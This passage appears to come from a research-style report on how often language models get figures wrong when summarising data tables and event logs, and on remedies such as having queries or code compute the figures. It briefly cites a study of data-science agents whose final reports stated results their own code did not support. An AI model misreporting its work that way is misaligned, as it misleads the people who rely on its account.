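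Annotators can disagree more about longer sentences. One report credited a long list of statistics to "Dwyane Dragic", a player who does not exist. Two annotators took him to be Goran Dragic and found seven errors, three of them in numbers. The third took him to be Lou Williams and found nine errors, seven of them in numbers.

The method counts a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world. For example, the systems often named a team's next opponent, although their data did not include the next game, and a correct guess would not count as an error. Under this report's definition, a correctly guessed figure in a log summary is still an error because the log does not support it.

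### Wrong numbers in the 2021 shared task

In 2021, Thomson and Reiter published 60 marked reports by the same three systems for a competition in detecting such errors. Wrong numbers were the most common error, with 474 cases, followed by 334 wrong words and 317 wrong names. Annotators also marked 51 context errors, which are true statements that mislead, and 37 statements they could not check.

The wrong numbers included both copying errors, such as giving a player 20 points instead of 10, and computing errors, such as getting the half-time score wrong when adding up the quarters. Both kinds were common, but there are no separate counts. Wrong numbers were no more frequent at the end of a report than at the beginning.

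Some of the errors classed as wrong words are computing errors. A "double-double" means that a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, so a writer has to compare five figures with a threshold before using the term. The systems got this wrong 23 times. The phrase "most runs failed" in a log summary also depends on an unstated count.

The three systems date from 2017 to 2020 and learned to write basketball reports from examples, so we can infer little about current models from their error rates. Thomson and Reiter suggested a standard in 2020 that is still useful: fewer than one error per published sports story, preferably 0.1, and fewer than 0.001 per report that supports medical decisions.

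### Fresh data and open models in 2024

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested general language models on data downloaded between November 2023 and January 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. There were 100 test inputs for each of five tasks:

- a five-day weather forecast from readings at regular intervals
- a caption for a health time series, such as life expectancy or Covid-19 cases
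- a summary of an ice hockey game
- a description of a phone
- a short description of a person, company, country or film from the database Wikidata

Three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and GPT-3.5 each wrote a paragraph per input, with instructions to add nothing the data did not support. A hundred crowdworkers marked 20 texts each. Their median time was 47 minutes, a little over two minutes per text and far less than the basketball annotators took.

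Human annotators found at least one error in 86% of Llama 2's texts, 81% of Mistral's and 76% of Zephyr's, an average of 81% for the three open models. They found errors in 61% of GPT-3.5's texts. When GPT-4 judged the same texts, it found errors in 89% to 94% of the open models' texts and 76% of GPT-3.5's.

The two kinds of time series were among the hardest inputs. The crowdworkers marked an average of 5.7 to 10 errors in each of the open models' forecasts, and at least 90% of the forecasts had one or more. Health captions were shorter and averaged 2.3 to 3.2 errors, and 85% to 88% of them had at least one.

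Kasner and Dušek used broader categories than the basketball studies, so their results do not show how many of the errors were in numbers. The table compares the two schemes with the error types for log summaries. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| Basketball reports | Kasner and Dušek | Closest type in a log summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Incorrect | Copying, computing or scale error |
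| Wrong name | Incorrect | Copying error, if a figure is attached to the wrong thing |
| Wrong word | Incorrect | Computing error, if the word implies a calculation |
| Context error | Misleading | None |
| Not checkable | Not checkable | Unsupported figure |

The published examples include several of these error types. In one hockey game, the home team lost 1–5. Llama 2 gave the correct score but named the home team as the winner, and Zephyr reported both a 5–0 victory and a final score of 1–5. In a weather forecast, Llama 2 wrote that the rain would last for three hours. The data had a field labelled "3h" for the amount of rain in a three-hour period, and the model had apparently treated the label as a duration.

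In preliminary runs, Kasner and Dušek also noticed that models guessed the unit when the data did not state one. The guess was usually right for temperatures but less certain for wind speed, which could be in metres per second or kilometres per hour. They therefore added units to the data before the main test, so the error rates they report may be lower than those for raw exports without units.

### Newer models on the same data

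Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent ran newer models on the same five tasks in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026). They mainly wanted to train small models to write more accurately, but they also tested models without extra training. The table shows results for the latter, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. It gives the average number of errors per text, followed in brackets by the share of texts with at least one error.

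| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 6.10 (99%) | 3.37 (98%) | 2.53 (92%) | 0.76 (49%) |
| Health series | 2.11 (87%) | 1.20 (73%) | 0.99 (61%) | 0.53 (38%) |
| Phones | 1.22 (71%) | 1.17 (69%) | 0.49 (34%) | 1.05 (57%) |
| Ice hockey | 1.38 (73%) | 0.59 (40%) | 0.63 (47%) | 0.37 (26%) |
| Wikidata | 0.74 (46%) | 0.27 (22%) | 0.45 (33%) | 0.12 (11%) |

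Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both kinds of time series, but larger models are not always more accurate. Gemma3-27B made 4.98 errors per weather forecast, slightly more than the 1-billion-parameter version's 4.66 and about twice as many as Qwen3-32B.

Song and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 0.68 errors per text overall, including 0.47 statements that GPT-5.1 could not check against the data. However, these figures match the averages over four tasks, excluding Wikidata, while the Qwen3 averages cover all five. Over all five tasks, GPT-4.1 averages 0.57 errors per text, including 0.40 uncheckable statements and 0.11 that contradict the data.

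For logs, that breakdown is too favourable, because more than half of the uncheckable statements came from phone descriptions, where a model may add things it learned about phones in training. Weather forecasts averaged 0.76 errors each, of which 0.34 contradicted the data, and health captions averaged 0.53, of which 0.21 did. Contradictions were therefore the largest category of error in GPT-4.1's time-series summaries, and 29% of forecasts and 21% of captions contained at least one.

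The error counts also depend on which model is the judge. In Qwen3-32B's outputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found more errors than GPT-5.1 per forecast (3.69 against 2.53) and per health caption (1.60 against 0.99), but fewer for phones (0.10 against 0.49). The published results for GPT-4.1 come only from GPT-5.1, a model from the same company. Kasner and Dušek had left GPT-4 out of their own comparison because models tend to favour their own outputs, and a milder form of that bias could have lowered GPT-4.1's error counts.

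Three researchers involved in the work marked a smaller set of 240 texts by hand, none of them written by GPT-4.1. They found that Qwen3-1.7B without extra training made 3.89 errors per forecast and 1.92 per health caption. The larger models in this set had extra training for most tasks, so there are no hand-marked results for a large model without extra training on either kind of time series.

### What extra training changed

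Song and colleagues trained some models on about 40,000 pairs of simple facts and human-written sentences. This reduced Qwen3-32B's errors from 2.53 to 1.86 per forecast and from 0.99 to 0.43 per health caption.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the same training raised the number of errors per forecast from 6.10 to 16.66. The average forecast also grew from 126 tokens to 767, so errors per 100 tokens fell from 4.8 to 2.2, but someone correcting a whole forecast would still have more errors to fix.

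The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on texts that the larger model had written from similar data. The best version made 0.36 errors per health caption, fewer than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 rated its coverage of the important content at 2.94 out of 5, compared with 2.93 before training, so it does not seem to have made so few errors by leaving more out.

Weather remained difficult even after this training. For example, a published forecast for Goulding, a town in the United States, gives 7.46°C and overcast skies for 4 January, but that reading is from 6 pm on 3 January. The model had already used the noon reading for 3 January and apparently took the next row for the next day. The forecast for 7 January is 17.19°C and heavy rain, but all four readings for that day show overcast skies without rain, at 16.6°C or less. Both are copying errors, where the value may well be real but belongs to another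 time. A model could make the same mistake with a log that has several rows per day.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Accuracy on these tasks has probably improved a great deal. In 2024, GPT-4 found 8.2 to 9.7 errors per weather forecast by the 7-billion-parameter models. In 2026, GPT-5.1 found 3.37 per forecast by Qwen3-8B, the closest model in size. The newer forecasts were somewhat shorter, but errors per 100 tokens also fell, from 5.0–6.2 to 2.8, though the two studies may have counted tokens differently.

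The share of forecasts with at least one error hardly changed, however, going from 100% to 98%. This is what one would expect when texts contain several errors each. If errors occur independently, at an average of λ per text, the share of texts with at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

An average of 9 errors per text gives a 99.99% share of texts with at least one error, and an average of 3.37 gives 97%. The share falls substantially only when the average drops to around one or below. For GPT-4.1's 0.76 errors per forecast, the formula gives 53%, close to the 49% that GPT-5.1 found. A reader who needs a completely correct summary therefore gains little from a model that halves the number of errors but still makes several per text.

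Several differences between the studies make the size of the improvement uncertain. GPT-5.1 received more detailed instructions than GPT-4, including one to count repeated information as a single error, which may have lowered its counts. Kasner and Dušek also published their data and the models' texts in 2024, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The hand-marked results are not affected by the change of judge, and they also suggest an improvement. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B made 3.89 errors per forecast, while the much larger models of 2024 made at least 5.7. The annotators who marked the newer model's forecasts had experience with this kind of text and probably overlooked fewer errors than the crowdworkers did. Song and colleagues had also deliberately chosen inputs that led to errors. Both differences would tend to make the newer model look worse.

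Neither study covers the best models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and a current model might make far fewer than its 0.57 errors per text. That rate is nearly six times the 0.1 errors that Thomson and Reiter preferred for a sports story, even though most of these texts are shorter than their basketball reports.

### When every number is right

A summary can also describe a trend wrongly while giving correct figures. In Kasner and Dušek's study, GPT-3.5 wrote that life expectancy in Djibouti had "steadily increased" from 40.57 years in 1950 to 62.30 in 2021, "with some fluctuations in between". Both figures are correct, but the fluctuations contradict the word "steadily". GPT-4 marked the phrase as incorrect, along with the two correct figures, but the human annotator marked nothing.

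The two figures cannot establish whether the increase was steady. With one value *x* per year, they determine only the sum of 71 yearly changes:

$$x_{2021} - x_{1950} = \sum_{i=1951}^{2021} (x_i - x_{i-1}) \approx 21.7 \text{ years}$$

A rise of about 0.3 years per year would produce this total, but so would a long decline followed by a rapid recovery, so checking only the first and last values would miss the error. A program would have to examine every change, and someone would first have to decide how large a dip "steadily" allows.

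A rule that allows "steadily" whenever the values never fall would still permit misleading summaries. Song and colleagues' data include the share of people in Thailand with at least one Covid-19 vaccination, which rose from 0% in February 2021 to 79.51% in September 2022. About 63% of that rise came in the first 39% of the period, and the share grew by only two percentage points in the last six months. The share never fell, but "steadily" would give the wrong impression. Song and colleagues' small trained model avoided the problem by giving only the first and last values with their dates.

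GPT-4.1 averaged 0.53 errors per health caption, of which 0.16 were misleading statements, a larger proportion than in any other task. It is unclear how many of these involved trend words. Summaries of logs can easily have the same problem. If a server had 2, 8, 1, 3 and 9 failures from Monday to Friday, a summary could report that failures "rose steadily from 2 to 9", which gives both numbers correctly but hides the drop on Wednesday.

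## Observation of products and workplaces

In all the tests described so far, researchers chose the data and told the models what to write. In ordinary use, people ask their own questions, and usually nobody checks the answers against a record. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) examined existing conversations. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, consists of 400 dialogues from a public collection of a million chats between people and 25 models.

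### Errors in real conversations

Each dialogue has two question-and-answer pairs, and the annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 pairs (31.4%). Of the 24 topics, number problems and questions about dates and times both had the highest error rate, 60%. Questions about AI models were next at 42%, and six topics, including jokes and greetings, had no errors.

The 60% figures come from small samples. Ren and colleagues do not give the number of dialogues per topic, but the average is about 17 dialogues, or 33 pairs. If 18 of a topic's 30 pairs contained errors, the 95% confidence interval would be 42% to 75%. If 6 of 10 did, it would be 31% to 83%, which includes the average for all topics.

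The definition of an error is also broad. Only 157 of the 251 faulty answers, or about 20% of all answers, conflicted with known facts. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request. In one of these, someone asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug instead, which it could do without saying anything false. The remaining nine answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model tried to solve a school puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball, but its algebra was inconsistent from one step to the next.

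The typical words in the topic about date errors include "today", "yesterday", "tomorrow" and "current", so some users were probably asking for the current date, which a model without access to a clock can only guess. These errors may therefore have little to do with reading timestamps.

Ren and colleagues removed any dialogue with a question of more than 156 words, which excludes logs with more than about 20 rows like those in the example log. They also removed programming questions because these are hard to mark objectively. The chats date from April to August 2023, before models had reasoning modes, so the rates do not apply to current products.

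Three trained annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59) about what was an error in the first 200 dialogues, and one of them marked the other 200 alone. Six open models tested on finding the same errors missed between 28% and 72% of them. The model that missed the fewest was wrong about nearly half of the answers it flagged.

### Google's Health Coach

A fitness tracker's record is an event log, and Google's Health Coach summarises it for people who mostly have no reason to check the summaries. In August 2026, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* reported a wave of social media complaints that the coach described workouts that had never happened. The owner of a Fitbit Inspire, a basic wristband, received a workout summary with statistics on exercise form and wrote, "All of these stats are made up," pointing out that the band cannot analyse form.

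If the owner is right about what the band measures, this is a good example of unsupported figures. A faulty sensor might record a wrong heart rate, but it could not produce a measurement that the device does not take. The figures must have come from the model or another source connected to the app.

When a summary reports a workout that never happened, the source of the error is harder to identify. A tracker may mistake a brisk walk to the shops for exercise and log a session. A summary of that session would be faithful to the log, but its reader would see an invented workout. The same could happen if the app imported a session twice or under the wrong date. Sanuj Bhatia (2026) reports in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* that Google promised the app would exchange data with several other health platforms. That exchange would create more opportunities for such mistakes.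 To tell whether the error came from the log or the summary, someone would have to check the stored sessions for that day. If the workout is not among them, the log does not support the summary.

The data are sometimes faulty. Davies (2026), in *Google Health isn’t showing Fitbit users their daily vitals*, reported that skin-temperature and heart-rate-variability readings disappeared from the app in November and that Google said it was looking into the problem. Any skin temperature in a summary of those days would have been unsupported. Users have also found wrong nutrition figures in the app's food tracking, according to TechRadar's *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’*. These too could have come from the model or from a faulty entry in a food database.

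Complaints cannot show how often the coach is wrong, because nobody outside Google knows how many summaries it has written or how many errors users overlook. If users make *c* justified complaints about *N* summaries, and they notice and report a share *r* of the faulty ones, then

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{c}{r\,N}$$

In an invented example, a product receives 500 complaints about 10 million summaries. The error rate would be 0.005% if users reported every faulty summary, but 5% if they reported one in a thousand.

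Some reviewers liked the product. Evans (2026), in *I wanted to hate Google Health's new AI Coach chatbot*, came to like it after using it for a week in June. Bhatia found the app much improved after two months, in a review published three days before TechRadar's report of invented workouts. Bhatia mainly objected that the AI remembered too much and that users had too little control over their data.

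Favourable reviews measure accuracy no better than complaints do. A reviewer might receive seven evening recaps and three workout summaries in a week. Even if the reviewer checked all ten and found no errors, the true share of faulty summaries could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The reviewers' trackers, workouts and connected apps may also have differed from those of the people who complained.

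TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'* reported that Google has released an update that lets users hide the coach. Hiding it removes the summaries from view but does not make them more accurate. Users were still complaining at the end of November, according to Stinson's *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (2026).

Researchers can investigate coding agents' reports more thoroughly because the agents' actions are recorded. In Yang and colleagues' case of the miscounted to-do files, the session record shows both the correct number and the steps that led to it, whereas a screenshot of a workout summary shows neither.

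### Security incident reports at Google

Workplace studies can avoid part of this problem by giving experts both the summary and the record. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, did this with 18 security analysts at Google. They selected 50 incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five types, such as malware and phishing. Each incident file resembles an event log with long text entries. It describes what triggered the investigation, then lists the comments analysts made as they worked, including guesses that later proved wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model of the time, summarised each file in two or three sentences.

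Fifteen of the analysts read the files and compared the model's summaries with those colleagues had written when the incidents happened. The summaries were labelled only A and B, in random order. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They mentioned factual errors in the model's summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and in the human summary in nine (4%).

Many of the errors involved who did what, or in what order. One summary gave the incident's codename as the name of the malware, which resembles a copying error. Another implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had run and only the second was stopped. A third stated that a project's owner was working to improve its security, a claim that appeared nowhere in the file.

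The 42% is not the share of summaries with errors, because about four analysts judged each summary and one bad summary could count several times. The analysts were explaining a preference, so they may not have mentioned every error they noticed. The researchers who sorted the explanations had no access to the files and could not check the analysts' claims. One analyst complained of "many hallucinations" in a summary that a colleague had written, apparently mistaking it for the model's.

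In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts until they were satisfied, then stated how much they had needed to change.

| Extent of changes | Adding details | Correcting factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 7 | 10 |
| Quite a bit | 13 | 10 |
| Somewhat | 12 | 13 |
| A little | 22 | 11 |
| Not at all | 17 | 27 |
| No answer | 4 | 4 |

Of the 71 drafts with an answer, 44 (62%) needed at least a small factual correction. This is higher than the 42% in the comparisons, probably because the analysts now had to answer a direct question about errors and produce a correct text themselves.

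One of these drafts contained three errors. It described the affected users as employees when they were contractors. It stated that investigators had identified one of the two users when they had identified neither, a wrong count that searching the draft for digits would not find. It also stated that the investigators had closed the case because no action was needed, when they had closed it because they had too little data to continue.

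The analysts caught such errors by reading the file, and some found this tiring. One said that when the model made things up, checking and correcting its draft took longer than writing a new summary. On average, analysts spent 250 seconds on a summary when they started from a draft and 310 seconds without one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). They had not investigated the incidents themselves, and an analyst summarising their own case might notice errors sooner.

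Two other analysts then compared edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). This is good evidence that the model was useful as an assistant, but the analysts were judging overall quality, so it does not show that the editors had removed every error. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may let errors through, as even the annotators of the basketball reports did.

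The study provides almost no evidence about errors involving time, because the researchers told the model to leave out dates, and summaries of two or three sentences have little room for durations or totals. A newer model would probably make fewer of the other errors.

### Log summaries at Volvo Cars

In *From Logs to Lessons*, Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology studied summaries of ordinary software logs. They observed eight testers at Volvo Cars looking for the causes of five real test failures, with logs ranging from 8 to 727 megabytes. In half of the ten sessions, the tester also had summaries written by GPT-4o. The testers had an hour for each failure and described their thinking as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

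Logs of this size do not fit into a model's context, so the Volvo tool splits a log into pieces, has the model summarise each piece, and then has it merge the summaries. Ordinary code cleans the log first, and each message reaches the model with the number of times it occurred. A published example summary reports that two sessions had the same error 32 times, and the model probably copied this figure from its input instead of counting.

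The model could still get counts wrong when it merges the summaries. If a message occurs in several pieces, the model has to add its counts, but the published instructions for merging mention only common points and unique details. The example is also ambiguous, because "Both sessions reported the same error 32 times" could mean 32 errors in total or 64.

The testers complained mainly that the model's summaries included many irrelevant messages and treated them all as about equally important. One tester noticed that a summary described normal behaviour as a fault, and said this might have misled someone with less experience. Testers also said the summaries lacked background information, such as what a failed test was supposed to do. Some testers made new summaries from filtered logs, and all of them found these more useful.

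Ekström and colleagues asked the testers how accurate the summaries seemed and whether they had ever felt misled, but did not count wrong figures. But most testers read a summary only at the start and then turned to the log. Several went to the log first, and some had to be reminded that there was a summary. The testers caught misjudged messages because they knew the system, but even an experienced tester could easily have missed a wrong number of occurrences, which would stand out less.

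Two testers thought a bad summary would do little harm because they would have to read the log anyway. That reasoning does not apply to people who see only the summary, such as most fitness tracker owners.

Summaries did not clearly make the work easier. On a scale from 0 to 100, median workload was 63 with summaries and 58.5 without. Testers reported more effort with summaries (65 against 30) but less frustration (20 against 30). With five sessions of each kind, these differences may reflect the particular faults and testers rather than the summaries.

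Some of the misleading information was already in the logs. Testers complained that developers ignored the company's logging rules and often marked messages about minor problems as "fatal". If a log contains three such messages, a summary that reports three fatal errors is correct about the count, and recomputation would confirm it. A tester who knows the system would ignore all three, but a reader with only the summary would expect a serious failure.

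## Tests of computing the figures outside the model

In the Volvo tool, ordinary code counted how often each message occurred before GPT-4o wrote anything, so the model only had to copy the number. The main remedy for wrong figures is to use ordinary software for all counting and adding. The model turns a question into a database query or a short program, the software runs it on the whole log, and the model puts the result into words.

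For the example log, a question about failed runs could lead to this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM runs WHERE status = 'failed';
```

When a database computes a figure, the model needs only the question, the column names and the result, so the length of the log hardly matters. Errors are still possible, because the query may compute the wrong thing or the model may misreport the result.

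In *LogCopilot*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind for software logs. It first looks up how a log's messages are worded, since a query has to match that wording. GPT-4o then writes a query in LogQL, the language of the log-storage system Grafana Loki. If Loki rejects the query, the model receives the error message and can try again up to three times. The model then writes a report with the answer, an explanation and the query. In one example, a user asks for the most common errors while writing data blocks in the past three hours, and the report lists 489 of one type, 19 of a second and 7 of a third.

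In the researchers' test, the tool correctly answered 76.8% of 400 questions about logs from four systems. The largest log had 11 million messages, far too many to fit in a model's context. GPT-4o answered only 31.8% of the questions correctly when it had five worked examples but no way to look up the message formats, so most of the difficulty was in knowing what the log contains.

### Figures computed in advance

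Engineers can also write the code themselves in advance, so that the model receives the same set of figures every time. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) prints a prompt of this kind, which gives a health agent the wearer's average deep sleep (75.33 minutes) and its standard deviation (19.90 minutes), a measure of how much the nights vary. Engineers can test such code once, and the model doesn't have to write a query, which it could get wrong.

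However, the figures only cover the questions the engineers thought of. If the wearer asks how many nights had less than an hour of deep sleep, the average and standard deviation aren't enough to determine the answer. Any exact number the model gives will be an unsupported figure, even though the answer could be computed from the tracker's log.

*Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used by IBM's support teams that combines models with fixed code. The tool groups log lines that differ only in details such as a block number. Models label one line from each group, for example as an error or a slow response. Ordinary code then copies the label to the rest of the group and does the counting. In a case from finance, this reduced 425,000 lines to 74.

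The counting is exact, but each of those 74 labels covers about 5,700 lines on average, so one wrong label can make a total wrong by thousands. Copying labels does not seem to add many errors. On two of three datasets, it almost always gave the same labels as a model that read every line. On the third, at least one method failed in 62 cases. Copying was right in 28 of these, and reading every line was right in 21.

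### Supplying the figure instead of the records

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, measured how much it helps to give a model an estimated figure. They turned the synthetic part of Oolong into questions with two possible answers, such as whether to handle a problem immediately or keep monitoring it, depending on whether more than 100 users had reported an error. Qwen 3.6 (35 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion) answered 174 matched questions, one per input, using either the full records or a figure that separate software had estimated.

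| 174 matched questions | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Full records, answering directly | 28.7% | 43.1% |
| Full records, working step by step | 31.0% | 36.2% |
| Supplied figure | 92.0% | 99.4% |

The first two rows understate how well the models read records, because the researchers marked 80 inputs as wrong for exceeding a limit of 150,000 tokens. On the 94 inputs that fitted, the better of the reading methods scored 57.4% for Qwen and 79.8% for Gemma, still far below the 96.8% and 100% the models scored when given the figure. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, so Qwen gained very little from reading the records.

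The software used Oolong's labels, so it did not have to identify the relevant records itself. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of having a good figure, but not how easy it is to get one from raw text.

A larger set of 3,969 questions about the same inputs tested whether the models drew the right conclusion from a figure. Qwen scored 89.0% with estimated figures and 93.0% with exact ones, and Gemma scored 99.2% and 100.0%. Qwen still got 7% of the questions wrong when it had the exact figure and the rule for using it. *Before You Continue* found a similar weakness in models that had the elapsed time but missed that a limit had passed.

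The researchers also replaced the figures with false ones that should have reversed the answers. Qwen gave the answer that fitted the false figure 92.8% of the time, and Gemma always did. A model whose job is to put results into words should behave this way, but it will probably also repeat a wrong result from a faulty query without correcting it.

For 1,200 of these questions, the models could write a Python program instead of estimating the figures, and both scored 100%. With estimates, Qwen scored 91.1% and Gemma 99.3% on the same questions. Writing programs increased the average length of Qwen's answers from about two tokens to 1,260. Conditions were close to ideal for code because the records were neatly structured and each question came with an explicit rule.

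### Text that does not divide into rows

Code had the opposite effect on Oolong's Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 run code and search single utterances by keyword, for up to five steps. It scored 16.15 points lower on single episodes and 17.67 points lower on pairs of episodes than when it read the full transcripts.

A table has one row per event, but the players in a transcript may discuss a single spell over many turns, return to it an hour later, or revise afterwards what happened. A program that counts matching lines therefore counts mentions of the spell rather than castings, and it misses any casting that the players describe in other words. Most questions also depended on dozens of details, which is a lot to find in five steps. The result is good evidence against a simple search tool, but a better one might do well. Bertsch and colleagues suggest studying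 how to divide a transcript to suit the question.

The items in the synthetic part of Oolong are separate, as in a table, but unlabelled, as in a transcript. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested coding agents on such inputs. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, compared those results with those of their own method on 199 questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens.

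| How GPT-5 worked | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the whole input | 59.2% |
| Searched the input as a coding agent | 71.8% |
| Wrote a script that sent items to other agents, then combined their results | 81.4% |

According to Lumer and colleagues, the ordinary coding agent judged items by search patterns, which can find a word like "prize" in a text message but can't determine whether the message is spam. In their own method, each agent reads the items it receives and a script combines the results. This method still scored only 69.3% on questions with numerical answers, although Oolong gives partial credit for near misses. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) had used a related method in which code calls a model on parts of the input. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that this related method raised GPT-5's score on Oolong from 44.0% to 56.5%.

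Some databases have the same mixture of neat columns and free text. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEMA-SQL* that SQL can add up a column of revenues but cannot recognise that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same customer, or tell from reviews which dish people liked. Their system adds calls to a language model to the query for such steps. The example log doesn't need these calls, because every run has a status. If it had only messages such as "disk full" and "no space left on device", the accuracy of a count of failures by cause would depend on how well a model sorted the messages, even if the counting itself were exact.

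### Queries that run and return a wrong figure

Ordinary software reliably catches queries that break the rules of the query language. In Xie and colleagues' test, letting the model repair rejected queries raised the share of valid ones from 65% to 85% on the hardest of the four systems. Averaged over all four, 93% of the final queries were valid, but only 76% of the answers were correct. Loki accepted the other valid queries, although they produced wrong answers.

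*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) reports the same pattern. Models wrote scripts to answer 133 questions about five types of security log. When GPT-5.4 scored zero on a question, its script always ran without an error but returned the wrong rows.

One task was to count failed logins to "root", the administrator's account. A model that had seen no sample messages searched for one wording of a failed login, missed another and scored zero. Another task was to find messages that broke the rules for assigning network addresses. The script's list of rules was incomplete, and it found only 19% of the violations. Spot checks of the violations it did report would have revealed almost no errors, because 99.8% of them were real.

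Scripts in Bash, a simple command language, also tended to fail when a calculation crossed midnight, as the one for run 1 in the example log does. The researchers therefore recommend Python.

People make such mistakes too. Luo and colleagues compared scripts by Gemini 3.1 Pro with scripts of the kind an analyst might write in under ten minutes. On complex questions, the analyst-style scripts had an average error rate of 34%, compared with 10% for Gemini's. The error rate combines missing rows and wrongly included ones. A model's query is therefore often better than one a person writes in a hurry, as an engineer would during an incident.

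#### Where the errors come from

Benchmarks for data agents, programs in which a model explores databases and writes code to answer questions, show in more detail what goes wrong. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, asked 104 questions about data spread over several databases. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly. GPT-5 then sorted a sample of the agents' wrong answers by cause:

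- 57% had a sound plan but faulty code
- 31% had a plan that could not have given the right answer
- 11% used the wrong data

A second model judge, GPT-5.4, put faulty code at 44% and bad plans at 42%, so those two categories are hard to separate. Both judges found that agents rarely picked the wrong data. The 57% score doesn't indicate accuracy on an ordinary log, because the researchers deliberately damaged the data, for instance by hiding dates in sentences. On the other hand, the marking ignored wrong statements that accompanied a correct answer, and those would be errors in a summary.

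One of the bad plans took the average of several averages. In the example log, the average run took 21.9 minutes. The daily averages are 25 minutes for 2 March, 18.8 for 3 March and 25 for 4 March, and their average is 22.9 minutes. This figure is a minute too high because the single run on 2 March counts as much as the three on 3 March.

*CODA-BENCH* (2026) also required agents to find the right files. In a sample of GPT-5.5's failures, 44.0% were caused by faulty code and 33.0% by not finding the data. The weaker Kimi-K2.6 failed more often from not finding the data (40.7%) than from faulty code (34.7%). When a user supplies a single log, the model doesn't have to search for the data, so the remaining errors are mostly in planning and code.

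Small mistakes in filters are common even in strong agents. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the best agent failed 101 of 420 tasks. Nearly three quarters of the causes of its wrong answers were wrong, extra or missing items, often because it chose a similarly named record or a slightly wrong filter. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) lists incorrect boundaries as a type of coding error. Run 2 in the example log began at exactly 00:00 on 3 March, so a filter for runs that started *after* midnight omits it and finds two runs that day instead of three.

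Agents for wearable data also make coding errors. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) evaluated one using 25 sets of tests and the help of seven data scientists. The agent's code passed 75.5% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, so these rates probably understate what current products can do.

Finally, a model can misreport a result that was computed correctly. *DSAEval* (2026) describes data-science agents whose final reports contained results that the code they had run did not support. Inserting the figures into the sentences with code could prevent some of these errors, though the words around a figure could still misdescribe it.

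### Questions with more than one right answer

Some queries are wrong because the question does not specify exactly what to compute. The table shows how different readings of two simple questions change the answers for the example log.

| Question | Reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs were there on 3 March? | Started that day in UTC | 3 |
| | In progress at any time that day in UTC | 4 |
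| | Started that day in New York (UTC−5) | 2 |
| What was the total running time? | Summed duration | 131.5 minutes |
| | Busy time | 116.5 minutes |

The second reading adds run 1, which crossed midnight, and the third drops run 2, which started on 2 March in New York time. The faulty filter for runs after midnight also gives a count of 2, so a reader who sees "two runs on 3 March" cannot tell whether the count comes from a different time zone or a programming error.

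An outright unit error is easier to recognise. The six durations add up to 7,890,000 milliseconds. Dividing by 1,000 gives 7,890 seconds, and a query that labels this result as minutes is wrong by a factor of 60:

$$\frac{7{,}890{,}000}{1{,}000} = 7{,}890 \text{ seconds} = 131.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The database would return 7,890 without an error, since the label is only a name for the column. The whole log spans 2,340 minutes, so 7,890 minutes could not be the busy time, but it could be a summed duration if more than three jobs had been running at once on average.

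Studies of model-written SQL queries contain similar cases. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists 44 cases of ambiguous questions, 15 of them about which rows to include or how to aggregate them. In another case, the model was asked for a recorded lap time and returned it in readable form, but the reference answer was the raw number of milliseconds. The readable form would usually be more helpful in a log summary.

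Benchmarks may make these problems look rarer than they are. Luo and colleagues removed ambiguous wording from their questions where they could, and Ma and colleagues reworded theirs until reviewers agreed on the answer. Someone asking about their own log has no one to edit the question, and the models that Shi and colleagues tested seldom asked for clarification.

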